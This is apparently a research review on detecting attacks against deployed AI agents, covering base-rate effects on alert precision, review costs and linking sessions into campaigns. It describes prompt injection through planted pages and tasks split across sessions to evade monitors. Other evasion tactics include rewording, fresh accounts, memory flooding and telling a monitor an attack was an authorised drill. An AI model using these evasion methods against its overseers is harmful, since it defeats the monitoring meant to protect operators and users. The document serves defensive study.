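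Weston and colleagues tested the peer-group method on about 4,000 accounts, 6% of which suffered fraud in the final month. It found frauds that were not unusual in the population as a whole. The conditions were favourable, since every account had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months. The researchers acknowledge that peer groups may not work for every account.

Another approach is to add up activity over time, as Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016) describe in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*. For each new transaction, a program collects the same card's transactions from the past 24, 60 or 168 hours, optionally limited to one country, type of merchant or type of payment. It counts them, totals the amounts, and passes these figures to a classifier along with the details of the new transaction. An otherwise ordinary €40 purchase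 may then look unusual because it is the ninth in a day.

Correa Bahnsen and colleagues also added a profile of the hours at which a customer usually shops. They used the von Mises distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a clock face, because an ordinary average of 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. is noon. On data from a large European card processor, these time features raised savings by 13% on average. Savings are the value of the fraud caught, minus the cost of handling alerts, as a share of all the money at risk from fraud.

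### An agent's profile, scored by hand

Fawcett and Provost's method needs few changes to work on a retailer's refund agent. For example, the operator might examine thirty days of refund sessions with no known fraud. It might find that the agent averaged four tool calls and a €40 refund per session, with standard deviations of one call and €15, and always returned the money to the account that had paid for the order.

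Today the agent makes seven tool calls, one of which changes the customer's payment details, and then sends €100 to a new account. With invented weights, the score is:

| Measure | Normal | This session | Departure | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4 ± 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum refunded | €40 ± €15 | €100 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Refunds to a new account | never | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
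| Total | | | | | 8.5 |

If the threshold is 6, this session raises an alert, and an analyst can see that the amount and the recipient contributed most to the score. The session of the customer who lies about a missing parcel has four tool calls and a €46 refund to the original card, so it scores only 0.4 and raises no alert. An honest customer who has closed an old bank account and returns a €100 coat could score 8.5, the same as the flagged session. Different weights would not separate those two sessions, because all three measures have the same values in both.

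The operator also has to decide whose behaviour to treat as normal. A payment card usually has one holder, whereas a refund agent may serve thousands of customers. If the shop sells both socks and sofas, a €100 refund is strange for socks but small for a sofa. A single average for the agent hides this difference, just as the combined call records hid the cloned phones. Comparing each refund with a peer group, such as refunds for the same type of product in the same week, could help. Running totals could help detect the polite liar, whose fifth €46 refund in a week would look odd even if each conversation did not, as long as the liar keeps using the same account.

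For an assistant that works through one person's email, the natural profile is that person's own history, meaning the tools the assistant normally uses for them and the people it sends files to. An attacker who plants text in an email has to make the agent depart from this routine. DriftNet's contact features are a small part of such a profile, but the rest of DriftNet is a classifier trained on attacks, so its results do not show how well a profile would work alone.

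### Why anomaly detection disappointed in network security

By 2010, researchers had tried for more than two decades to detect network intruders by looking for unusual traffic. That year, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed in *Outside the Closed World* that operators of real networks hardly used the results. They gave five reasons, which apply to agents to varying degrees.

Machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its examples than at identifying things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector with only normal examples has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the examples cover nearly all normal activity. They can't realistically cover the wording of conversations, because honest customers will always find new ways to describe a missing parcel. Tool calls are easier to cover because the operator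 decides which tools exist, and a month of sessions may well contain every common sequence of calls. However, the arguments of those calls can still be free text, such as the body of an email.

Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that a shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, whereas a false intrusion alert wastes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. An agent's operator can pause the action and ask the user to confirm it, which takes less effort than an investigation. This can work well against planted text, because a user who never wanted to send a contract to a stranger can say no. It doesn't work against a customer who is lying to get a refund, because that customer will confirm the request.

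Another difficulty is what they called the semantic gap. An alert means that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is malicious. An analyst can read an agent's conversation more easily than a log of network packets, though the conversation will not show whether the parcel arrived. A score made of a few named measures also helps the analyst find the part worth reading, while a score based on a text's distance from earlier texts in a numerical space gives much less guidance.

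The volume of network traffic and its mix of applications can also change greatly within seconds or hours, so there may be no stable pattern of normal behaviour to learn, although totals over longer periods fluctuate less. A general chatbot has the same problem in a severe form, since one user may want a poem, the next may want help with a tax form, and a third may paste in a hundred pages of code. This objection depends more than the others on what the agent is for.

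Finally, researchers had little realistic data for testing. Companies would not share their traffic, and the best-known public collections were about ten years old and partly simulated. Research on agents has a similar problem, because real conversations are private and many test traces come from generators. In the AgentDrift traces, for example, details of the invented users' worlds often revealed an attack. Artificial regularity is especially misleading when testing an anomaly detector, because if simulated users behave more uniformly than real ones, normal behaviour looks less varied than it is and the test will understate how many false alerts an operator would get. Real attackers may also imitate normal users, which a fixed set of test attacks does not capture.

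### Narrow agents

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim anomaly detection at a specific kind of attack in a specific setting. An agent with one job is closer to such a setting than an office network is. A refund agent may have six tools, a maximum payment and only a few usual sequences of actions. If it suddenly searches the staff directory, the operator can tell that this is unusual without a theory of all possible attacks.

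Results from 2026 give this argument some indirect support. At the same setting, the Beam probe flagged ordinary programming sessions only about a tenth as often as the harmless traces in its main test. The probe is a classifier, not an anomaly detector, but the result shows how much false alerts depend on the kind of harmless traffic a monitor receives. An operator should measure the false-positive rate on its own agent's sessions, because a published figure from a different mix of tasks may be wrong by a factor of ten.

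Conf-Guard's experiments are closer to a direct test, because its score includes how far a turn is from harmless turns. Its advantage over the best existing classifier was clear on attacks written by people and very small on attacks by GPT models. This would be expected if distance from normal helps most with attacks that classifiers handle badly. However, Conf-Guard combined the distance with classifier scores, so the comparison does not isolate what the distance contributed. The attacks were also jailbreaks of a model, so there were no tool calls to profile.

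An agent with a narrow job is also easier to protect without a detector. If a refund agent has no legitimate reason to search the staff directory, the operator can remove that tool, and if refunds must always go back to the original card, the payment software can enforce that rule. Fixed limits like these work against an attacker's first attempt and need no training data. An anomaly detector is most useful for actions that are rare but sometimes necessary, such as a refund to a new account after a customer has changed banks. Honest customers are also most likely to set off an alert with these actions.

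## What rare attacks do to alerts

Honest customers with unusual requests set off alerts too, and a retailer has far more of them than it has attackers. How often an alert is right depends on the monitor's recall r, its false-positive rate f and the base rate π. Out of N sessions, Nπ are attacks, and the monitor flags Nπr of them. The remaining N(1 − π) sessions are harmless, and it flags N(1 − π)f of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

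precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an operator has a million sessions a day, 0.1% of them attacks, and a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless sessions, which adds 4,995 false alerts. Precision is 900/5,895, or about 15%. At other base rates, the same monitor gives very different results:

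| Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all sessions are harmless in every row. Better recall would improve precision only slightly. At a base rate of 0.1%, catching all 1,000 attacks would raise precision to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 26%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

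### Alarms in a small office

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The example was an office with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, would affect 20 of those records. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate but with a recall of 70%, 58% of the alarms would still be real.

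Axelsson grouped each day's records into 100,000 events of ten. If the detector wrongly flagged one event in a thousand, the office would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, would have to deal with them.

Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring alarms, even with enough time to investigate every one. He had no experiments with security staff to draw on, so he based this prediction on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. If the same is true of people who review agents' conversations, a precision of 15% will waste their time and also lead them to dismiss real attacks.

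### Test sets full of attacks

Researchers who test agent monitors seldom report what would happen if attacks were rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of methods for detecting hijacked or abnormal agents. In test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

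For their own tests, Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark used to train DriftNet, and AgentDojo, which includes recorded runs of commercial models facing planted instructions. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift and set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They measured recall and the false-positive rate on 831 attacked and 825 harmless test traces, then used the formula to calculate precision at lower base rates. An earlier version of the study made attacks rare by discarding most of them, which made the margin of error about two and a half times as wide.

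| What the detector uses | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tool calls and behaviour | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| All words in the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

The detector based on tool counts also uses features such as trace length and the share of calls that send or change something. Its AUROC is 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, only one alert in 250 would be real.

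The word-based detector had perfect precision, but it relies on quirks of the program that generated the data. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training traces but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. The test set is also too small to show that this precision would hold when attacks are rare. The detector raised no false alerts on 825 harmless traces, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%, which would mean a precision of roughly 15% at a 0.1% attack rate. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 harmless sessions, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alerts.

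Precision also depends on how many of the harmless sessions look suspicious. The tool-count detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of those designed to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it looked suspicious. That drop is as large as the one caused by the attack rate falling from 2% to about 0.6%. The 7.6% in the table comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless traces looked suspicious. Tools absent from the training data can raise the false-positive rate further.

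Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta has released for anyone to use. At each step, a language model sees what the user asked for and what the agent has done, and judges whether the agent is now working towards something else. If the answer is yes for any step, AlignmentCheck flags the whole trace. The researchers ran it with two models:

| Model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
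|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On AgentDojo the two versions have nearly identical AUROCs, 0.930 and 0.934, but the Llama version raises more than four times as many false alerts, which an operator who compared only AUROCs would miss. The 32% result is the most encouraging, but it is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 20% to 59% because there were only 392 harmless AgentDojo traces, and Meta had already evaluated its prompt on this benchmark. At a 0.1% attack rate, even this version would have a precision of only about 2%.

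Some evaluations calculate precision but use a convenient base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, gives a precision of about 60% for its language-model judge "at realistic base rates". The base rate it uses is 8.1%, the share of rogue traces in its test set. If 0.1% of traces were rogue, with the same recall of 95.4% and false-positive rate of 5.6%, precision would be 1.7%.

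### Known base rates

No operator of a deployed agent appears to have published the share of its sessions that are attacks. The closest reliable figures are for payment cards. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, people made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, and about 17 million of these (0.015%) were fraudulent. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% for payments in person. Fraud made up a larger share of card spending, 0.033%, because the average fraudulent payment was €76, compared with about €36 for all payments.

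These percentages measure successful frauds, either by number of payments or by value. They exclude attempts that banks blocked, so the base rate for a bank's monitor is higher than they suggest. The value of fraud and the number of cases can also change at different rates. SigmaLive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m* reports that fraud across all types of payment in the euro area rose by 8% to €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, while the number of cases stayed at around nine million.

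The monitor in the million-session example would have a precision of 11% if 0.068% of agent sessions were attacks, and below 3% if 0.015% were. Research on card fraud often uses data with higher fraud rates than these. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (Showalter and Wu, 2019) used a well-known public set of 284,807 transactions from a European bank, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. That is more than ten times the overall European rate for 2024.

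For AI systems, the highest published rate comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* classifies 13,799 of 137,014 items there as injections, or about 10%. This figure counts attempts, broadly defined. The largest category is text that tells an agent to adopt another identity, and the second largest is advertising. An earlier sample differed by 8.78 percentage points because it covered a period when a single agent was posting injections at a high rate. One active attacker can therefore change a base rate a great deal. Agents on Moltbook also read strangers' posts all day, so its rate is a poor guide to what a retailer's refund agent would face.

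The open web is at the other extreme, with about eight affected pages in a million. The keyword search by Khodayari and colleagues returned 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 contained real injections. The rest included tutorials and news articles that quoted the same phrases. The search achieved 48% precision by page even at this low base rate because it wrongly matched only about nine pages in a million, close to the rate Axelsson had calculated. Such narrow rules also miss an unknown number of attacks.

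A monitor that looked for successful attacks would need a far lower false-positive rate than one that looked for attempts, because successes are rarer. If attempts made up 0.1% of sessions and 8% of them succeeded, the highest rate in the same researchers' tests, successes would make up 0.008% of sessions.

An operator cannot simply read the base rate off its monitor's alerts. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production system that blocks unwanted agent interactions, warns that block rates are not estimates of error rates. In the million-session example, the monitor flags 0.59% of sessions, almost six times the true attack rate. If the operator knows the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, it can correct for this. The flagged share is q = πr + (1 − π)f, so

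π = (q − f) / (r − f).

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to online content labelled by language models. For rare events, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate, f. In the example, an operator who uses the true f of 0.5% gets the correct estimate of 0.1%. Using 0.45% instead gives 0.16%, 0.55% gives 0.04%, and 0.6% gives a negative estimate. A 10% relative error in recall, the same size as the error in f at 0.45% or 0.55%, only moves the estimate to between 0.09% and 0.11%.

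### Room for 500 reviews

Suppose the operator's analysts can review 500 alerts a day. If they pick 500 of the 5,895 alerts at random, they will find about 76 attacks. They would find more by reviewing the 500 alerts with the highest scores, which is the same as raising the threshold until only 500 alerts remain. If recall at that threshold is 40% and the false-positive rate is 0.01%, they will find 400 attacks and read 100 harmless conversations.

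How much an operator gains this way depends on which cases the monitor scores highest. Here, only the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates below about 0.05% matters, which is one two-thousandth of the range that the AUROC covers. A monitor that separates attacks well in the middle of the range may still give its highest scores to unusual but honest customers. A more useful test than the AUROC is therefore to fix the number of reviews and count the attacks among them.

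*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports such a test, but for agents' false claims to have completed a task, not for attacks. When reviewers could look at 10% of traces, a small classifier found 72% of the false claims, and half of the traces it flagged contained one. The strongest language-model judge found only 13% of the false claims. From these figures, about 7% of all traces contained a false claim, so false claims were probably much more common than attacks are.

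When analysts can do only a fixed number of reviews, they find a smaller share of attacks as attacks increase. With 500 reviews a day, they can confirm at most half of 1,000 attacks, but at most a tenth if a campaign raises the number to 5,000, however good the ranking is. Pooling alerts from the same account could let one review cover several sessions.

### Ignoring, refusing, holding or reviewing

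An operator also has to decide what happens to a flagged session. In Showalter and Wu's cost table for card fraud, a false alarm takes time to correct, while a missed fraud costs the company $2.40 for every dollar stolen, plus the work of dealing with the loss. They found that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was uncorrelated with the money a model saved.

The same approach works for refunds. Suppose that a successful attack costs a retailer €80, wrongly refusing an honest customer costs €30 in complaints and lost business, and a review costs €4. Holding a refund for a day costs €2 in goodwill for each honest customer. If nobody reviews the held refunds, the day's wait still exposes 60% of the false claims, because the courier's delivery record arrives in time. If an analyst does review them, the verdict is always right. All of these numbers are invented, although €80 is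 close to the average fraudulent card payment. With the monitor from the million-session example, the daily cost of each policy for flagged sessions is:

| Policy | 0.01% attacks | 0.1% attacks | 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alert | €7,200 | €72,000 | €720,000 |
| Refuse the refund | €150,000 | €149,900 | €148,500 |
| Hold it for a day | €12,900 | €38,800 | €297,900 |
| Hold and review it | €30,400 | €33,600 | €65,700 |

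At 0.01%, ignoring the alerts is cheapest, so the monitor is not worth running at this threshold. Reviewing is cheapest in the other two columns, but at 1% it takes almost 14,000 reviews a day. If the retailer cannot review that many, refusing all flagged refunds costs about half as much as holding them.

If each successful attack instead cost €5,000, for instance because the agent had changed a supplier's bank details, ignoring the alerts would cost €450,000 a day even at 0.01%, so reviewing them would clearly be worthwhile. An operator should therefore set a lower alert threshold for dangerous actions than for small refunds.

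The best threshold also depends on the base rate, so tuning it on a test set with a different base rate causes problems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a sensible method, in which the designer assigns a penalty to every combination of correct label and decision, then chooses the threshold with the lowest average penalty. But its test set has 125 agent actions weighted towards hard cases, and only 42 of them are safe. A threshold tuned on this mix would probably send far too many actions to a human in ordinary traffic.

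### Automated second reviews

A language model could read every alert before an analyst does, which might make low precision harmless. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that a language-model judge takes about four seconds to reach a verdict, compared with 1.19 milliseconds for the small classifier. Judging all of a day's million sessions would take about 1,100 hours of model time, but judging only the 5,895 alerts would take six and a half hours. If the judge confirmed 90% of the real attacks and only 5% of the false alerts, 810 true and 250 false alerts would remain, raising precision from 15% to 76%. At a base rate of 0.01%, precision would rise from 1.8% to 24%.

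The judge's 5% error rate is the doubtful part of this calculation. A judge may achieve it on ordinary sessions, but the monitor sends it the harmless sessions that look most like attacks. In Abbasi and colleagues' test set, suspicious-looking traces made up 27% of the harmless traces but, by their figures, about 55% of the tool-count detector's false alerts. If the judge wrongly confirmed 30% of the false alerts, about 1,500 would remain and precision would be 35%. That error rate is plausible, since AlignmentCheck flagged 22% to 31% of all the harmless AgentDrift traces.

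Using a different model for the second review does not guarantee different mistakes. The Llama and Claude versions of AlignmentCheck agreed with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement comes from cases where both were right, so kappa does not measure shared errors directly. Automated reviewers can also have poor precision. On *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking programs, GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0% if 2% of the entries were bad.

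A second review also dismisses some real attacks. In the example, the judge dismisses 90 of the 900 attacks that the monitor caught, so the number missed rises from 100 to 190. Because the judge reads text that the attacker wrote, the attacker can try to manipulate the judge too. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by hiding tool results from its model, but this also prevents the model from finding the planted instruction.

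A second review helps most when it adds evidence the monitor did not have. A judge that rereads the polite customer's story about a missing parcel has no more reason to doubt it than the monitor did, but a program that checks the courier's delivery record might quickly show whether the parcel arrived. To find out whether the review works, an operator has to measure its errors on sessions the monitor has already flagged.

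## Linking conversations into campaigns

Evidence that is too weak in one session can be enough when combined across many, as with the polite liar's fifth refund in a week. But the operator has to be able to tell which sessions belong together, and attackers have good reason to hide this.

### Twenty sessions per user

Suppose a million people each have 20 sessions with an agent. One person in a thousand is an attacker, and all of an attacker's sessions are attacks. The monitor flags 30% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless sessions, so only 5.7% of the flagged sessions are attacks.

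The operator now counts alerts per user instead of acting on each one. If the monitor's errors are independent from one session to the next, the chance that a user has exactly k alerts is

C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions out of 20, and p is 0.3 for an attacker and 0.005 for anyone else. Adding up these chances gives the number of users who reach each count:

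| Alerts required | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 95,300 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 992 | 4,470 | 18% |
| 3 | 965 | 134 | 88% |
| 4 | 893 | 3 | 99.7% |

Flagging users only after three alerts catches about 96% of attackers, and 88% of the flagged users are attackers. The 5.7% figure came from the same weak monitor.

The improvement is so large because the evidence from each session multiplies. An alert is 60 times as likely in an attacker's session as in a harmless one (0.3 / 0.005), so each alert multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 60. Each session without an alert multiplies them by about 0.7. The odds start at 1 to 999. Three alerts and 17 quiet sessions raise them about 550-fold, which gives a 35% chance that the user is an attacker. With four alerts and 16 quiet sessions, the chance is 98%. The 88% in the table is an average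 over everyone with three or more alerts, and most attackers have more than three. Analysts should therefore start with the users who have the most alerts.

### Repeated errors

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because whatever makes one of a user's sessions look suspicious may be present in all of them. A security tester, for example, might paste hostile text into an agent every day. Suppose 1% of harmless users are like this and set off alerts in 20% of their sessions. About 79% of them would reach three alerts, adding some 7,900 harmless people to the list and reducing precision from 88% to about 11%.

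An ordinary test of the monitor would barely show the problem, since the false-positive rate over all harmless sessions rises only from 0.5% to 0.7%. Raising the number of alerts required does not help much. If the rule requires eight alerts, its precision is about 42%, but it catches only 23% of attackers. The operator could ask testers to register and then treat their alerts differently, though an attacker might register too.

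A monitor can also miss the same attacker repeatedly. If it caught every session from 30% of attackers and none from the rest, its recall per session would still be 30%, but counting alerts would never find the other 70%. Before relying on a count, an operator should check how alerts are distributed among known harmless users and among known attackers.

### A new account for every attack

An attacker can avoid a rule that flags accounts after three alerts by opening more accounts. If each attacker spreads the 20 sessions over five accounts, four sessions each, only 8% of those accounts reach three alerts, and 35% of attackers lose at least one account. If every session comes from a new account, the rule flags no accounts, and the operator must rely on single alerts, which have a precision of 5.7%.

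To recover what was lost, the operator needs something else that the sessions have in common:

| Signal | Why harmless sessions may share it | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Colleagues use one login | Open new accounts |
| Payment method | A company card pays for many users | Use more cards, perhaps stolen ones |
| Network address | An office or mobile network has one address | Rent addresses from a proxy service |
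| Device details | A family shares a tablet | Change devices or fake the details |
| Wording | Many people copy a popular prompt | Have a language model reword it |
| Target, such as a delivery address | Neighbours use one collection point | Use more targets |
| Planted page or document | Everyone who opens it is affected | Plant more pages |

An email address can also be such a link. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an address that reportedly also sent phishing messages.

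Banks and online platforms combine several signals to link accounts. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) groups accounts by hard links, such as a shared phone number, and by weaker soft links. Using both doubled the share of fraud accounts covered compared with hard links alone. The method still fails when a fraud ring keeps changing devices and identities, because its accounts then split into groups too small to notice. Rings can also hide among honest people who use the same devices, for example in an internet café, and new accounts have few links.

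When links are weak, the operator must also require more alerts before flagging a group of sessions. Suppose an office sends 2,000 harmless sessions from a single network address. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, these produce ten false alerts on average, so a threshold of three alerts would flag nearly every such office. To make false flags as rare as they were for single users, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 24. An attacker in that office with 20 sessions would add only six alerts to the usual ten and would probably go unnoticed.

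### Tracing attacks to a planted page

A planted page may be the only link between the sessions it affected. Card issuers have a similar problem after a shop or payment processor leaks card numbers. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that Visa and MasterCard had warned banks about compromised cards without naming the breached processor, and that banks were searching those cards' transactions for a common point of purchase. The processor, Global Payments, confirmed the breach the same day.

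Ranking shops by how many of their customers were defrauded favours large supermarkets, simply because they serve so many people. Ranking them by the share of customers who were defrauded favours tiny shops, where two victims among three customers may be a coincidence. Araujo, Almeida and colleagues (2020), in *BreachRadar*, solved this by assuming that thieves usually steal a card's details only once. They therefore divided a fixed amount of blame for each defrauded card among the places where its owner had used it.

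BreachRadar first divides each card's blame equally. It then gives every place a score,

θ = (z + α) / (n + α + β),

where z is the total blame the place has received and n is the number of cards used there. The constants α and β act like imaginary defrauded and safe cards, and they keep a small shop from getting an extreme score on little evidence. Next, each defrauded card divides its blame again in proportion to the new scores, and the two steps repeat until the scores settle.

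The same procedure could find a planted page. Suppose eight agents' sessions ended in a suspicious payment, and each agent had opened three pages: a homepage that 10,000 sessions opened, a software guide that 20 sessions opened, and a page opened in no other session. The three pages in each session start with equal shares of the blame. With α = 1 and β = 99, the guide scores 0.031, the one-off pages 0.013 each and the homepage 0.0004. The guide gets 69% of the blame in the next round, and its share settles at about 85% in later rounds. An analyst would read the guide first, even though all eight sessions had also opened the homepage.

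Araujo and colleagues applied BreachRadar to two collections of more than a billion real transactions each. When they inserted artificial breaches, it identified the compromised places with over 90% precision and recall, even when only 10% of the stolen cards had been used for fraud. In one collection, cancelling the cards used at suspected places would have prevented more than $2 million of fraud in six weeks, assuming each replacement card cost $10.

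An operator can trace a page this way only if the agent's logs record which pages it read. Zhang and colleagues' proposal for logging agents' work would have operators store a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes) of each retrieved passage. The hash matters because a page's author can remove the planted text later. Zhang and colleagues also suggest looking for a document that keeps appearing in unrelated users' search results. Without cardholders' fraud reports, an operator would often have to start from unconfirmed alerts. If those alerts had a precision of 15%, most of the sessions used to blame a page would be harmless.

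### A short memory of many sessions

Counting alerts works only if some of the sessions look suspicious, and an attacker may divide a task so that none do. In one session a user might ask which settings files exist, in another ask for a summary of one of them, and in a third ask for help sending the summary to an outside address. To detect this, a monitor has to compare the content of the sessions.

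*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, CSTM-Bench. It has 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless histories and 14 harmless histories that resemble attacks, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request. Only 109 user messages in about 1,100 sessions belong to an attack.

The benchmark has two versions. In the original, at least one session of every attack looks suspicious by itself. For the other, a language model reworded the suspicious sessions until a monitor that read one session at a time accepted them, or until six attempts had failed. The rewording kept web addresses, file names and similar details, so a monitor could still connect the sessions.

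Azarafrooz gave the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three views of each history: one session at a time, the full log of user messages, and a compressed memory of at most 50 messages. A ranking program scores each new message and discards the lowest-ranked one when the memory is full.

| What the model reads | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, suspicious-looking |
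|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Compressed memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model did worse with the full log than with the compressed memory, even though the log contains everything in the memory. It probably overlooked a few important messages among many harmless ones. Length limits were not the cause, because even the longest history took up less than a seventh of the text the model could accept.

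These numbers are too small for a precise comparison. Zero false alarms in 14 histories is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 19%. The rewording was also aimed at the monitor that read single sessions, so the result does not show how well the compressed memory would work against an attacker trying to evade it. Such an attacker could also change the file names and addresses.

A monitor that reads many sessions also gives attackers more chances to address it directly. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the attacker uses a final session to tell the monitor that the earlier sessions were part of an authorised security drill. The monitor cannot verify this, so the benchmark counts an attack as missed if the monitor withdraws its alert.

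### Magnet's record of what a user has obtained

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) object that compressing a memory means choosing which messages to keep before anyone knows which will matter. Their monitor, Magnet, records what the agent has produced for a user. They study an attack in which a user splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests and sends each to an agent with no memory of the others. In 1,080 runs with nine models, users got at least half of what they needed 18.7% of the time when they asked for everything in one message, 26% when they spread the task over several messages in one session, and 37.4% when they used a new session for each part. Splitting the task did not meaningfully help against two of the models.

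Magnet depends on an expert-written list of the components that each kind of attack requires. After a session, a language model reads only the agent's output and marks each component as 1 if the agent produced it and 0 if not. Magnet combines a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts as obtained if any session has a 1 for it. Suppose an attack needs four components, and three sessions have the records 1000, 0010 and 1010. The combined record is 1010, or two of the four. Magnet flags the user when the share of components obtained for any attack reaches the operator's chosen threshold.

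Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a monitor that judged each session separately and with one that kept a user's 20 most suspicious messages, an approach modelled on CSTM-Bench. All three used the same language model on 336 scenarios:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
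| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the gain comes from looking across sessions, whichever method is used. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, in which Magnet caught 126 attacks and the compressed memory caught 121. A difference of five attacks is weak evidence that Magnet is better.

The precision figures, and the F1 scores calculated from them, would be far lower where attacks are rare. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) omits F1 scores for this reason. Magnet's results imply about six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. If 0.1% of users were attackers, its precision would be about 2%. However, some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which are harder to dismiss than ordinary conversations and which an operator might want to catch anyway.

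Isak and Dressman also tested whether an attacker could fill the compressed memory by repeating one session's messages. With 25 copies, the compressed memory's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Results with fewer copies were erratic, and with 15 the compressed memory had higher recall than Magnet (71% against 62%). Repeated sessions should not affect Magnet's logical OR, so the changes in its recall give an idea of how noisy the test was.

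With the OR, one mistaken 1 stays in the record forever, a weakness that short tests may hide. Suppose an attack needs three components, and each harmless session has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly recording any one of them. After 20 sessions, fewer than one harmless user in a thousand has all three. After 200 sessions, a quarter of them do. Deleting old entries would limit this, but an attacker could then wait for the earlier components to be deleted before continuing.

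Magnet can only recognize attacks that experts have already broken into components. It also assumes that each attacker uses a single account and does not adapt. Isak and Dressman say that an obvious countermeasure for attackers is to spread the work over several accounts. They propose testing whether accounts can be linked through payment methods, device details, login tokens and network addresses, which are harder to change.

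### Campaigns that AI companies have reported

AI companies use such links. Their published cases mostly involve people misusing a model for their own purposes rather than tricking another company's agent, but connecting accounts is a similar task in both.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in one campaign, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. Wording was another clue, because a single request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, can suggest coordination.

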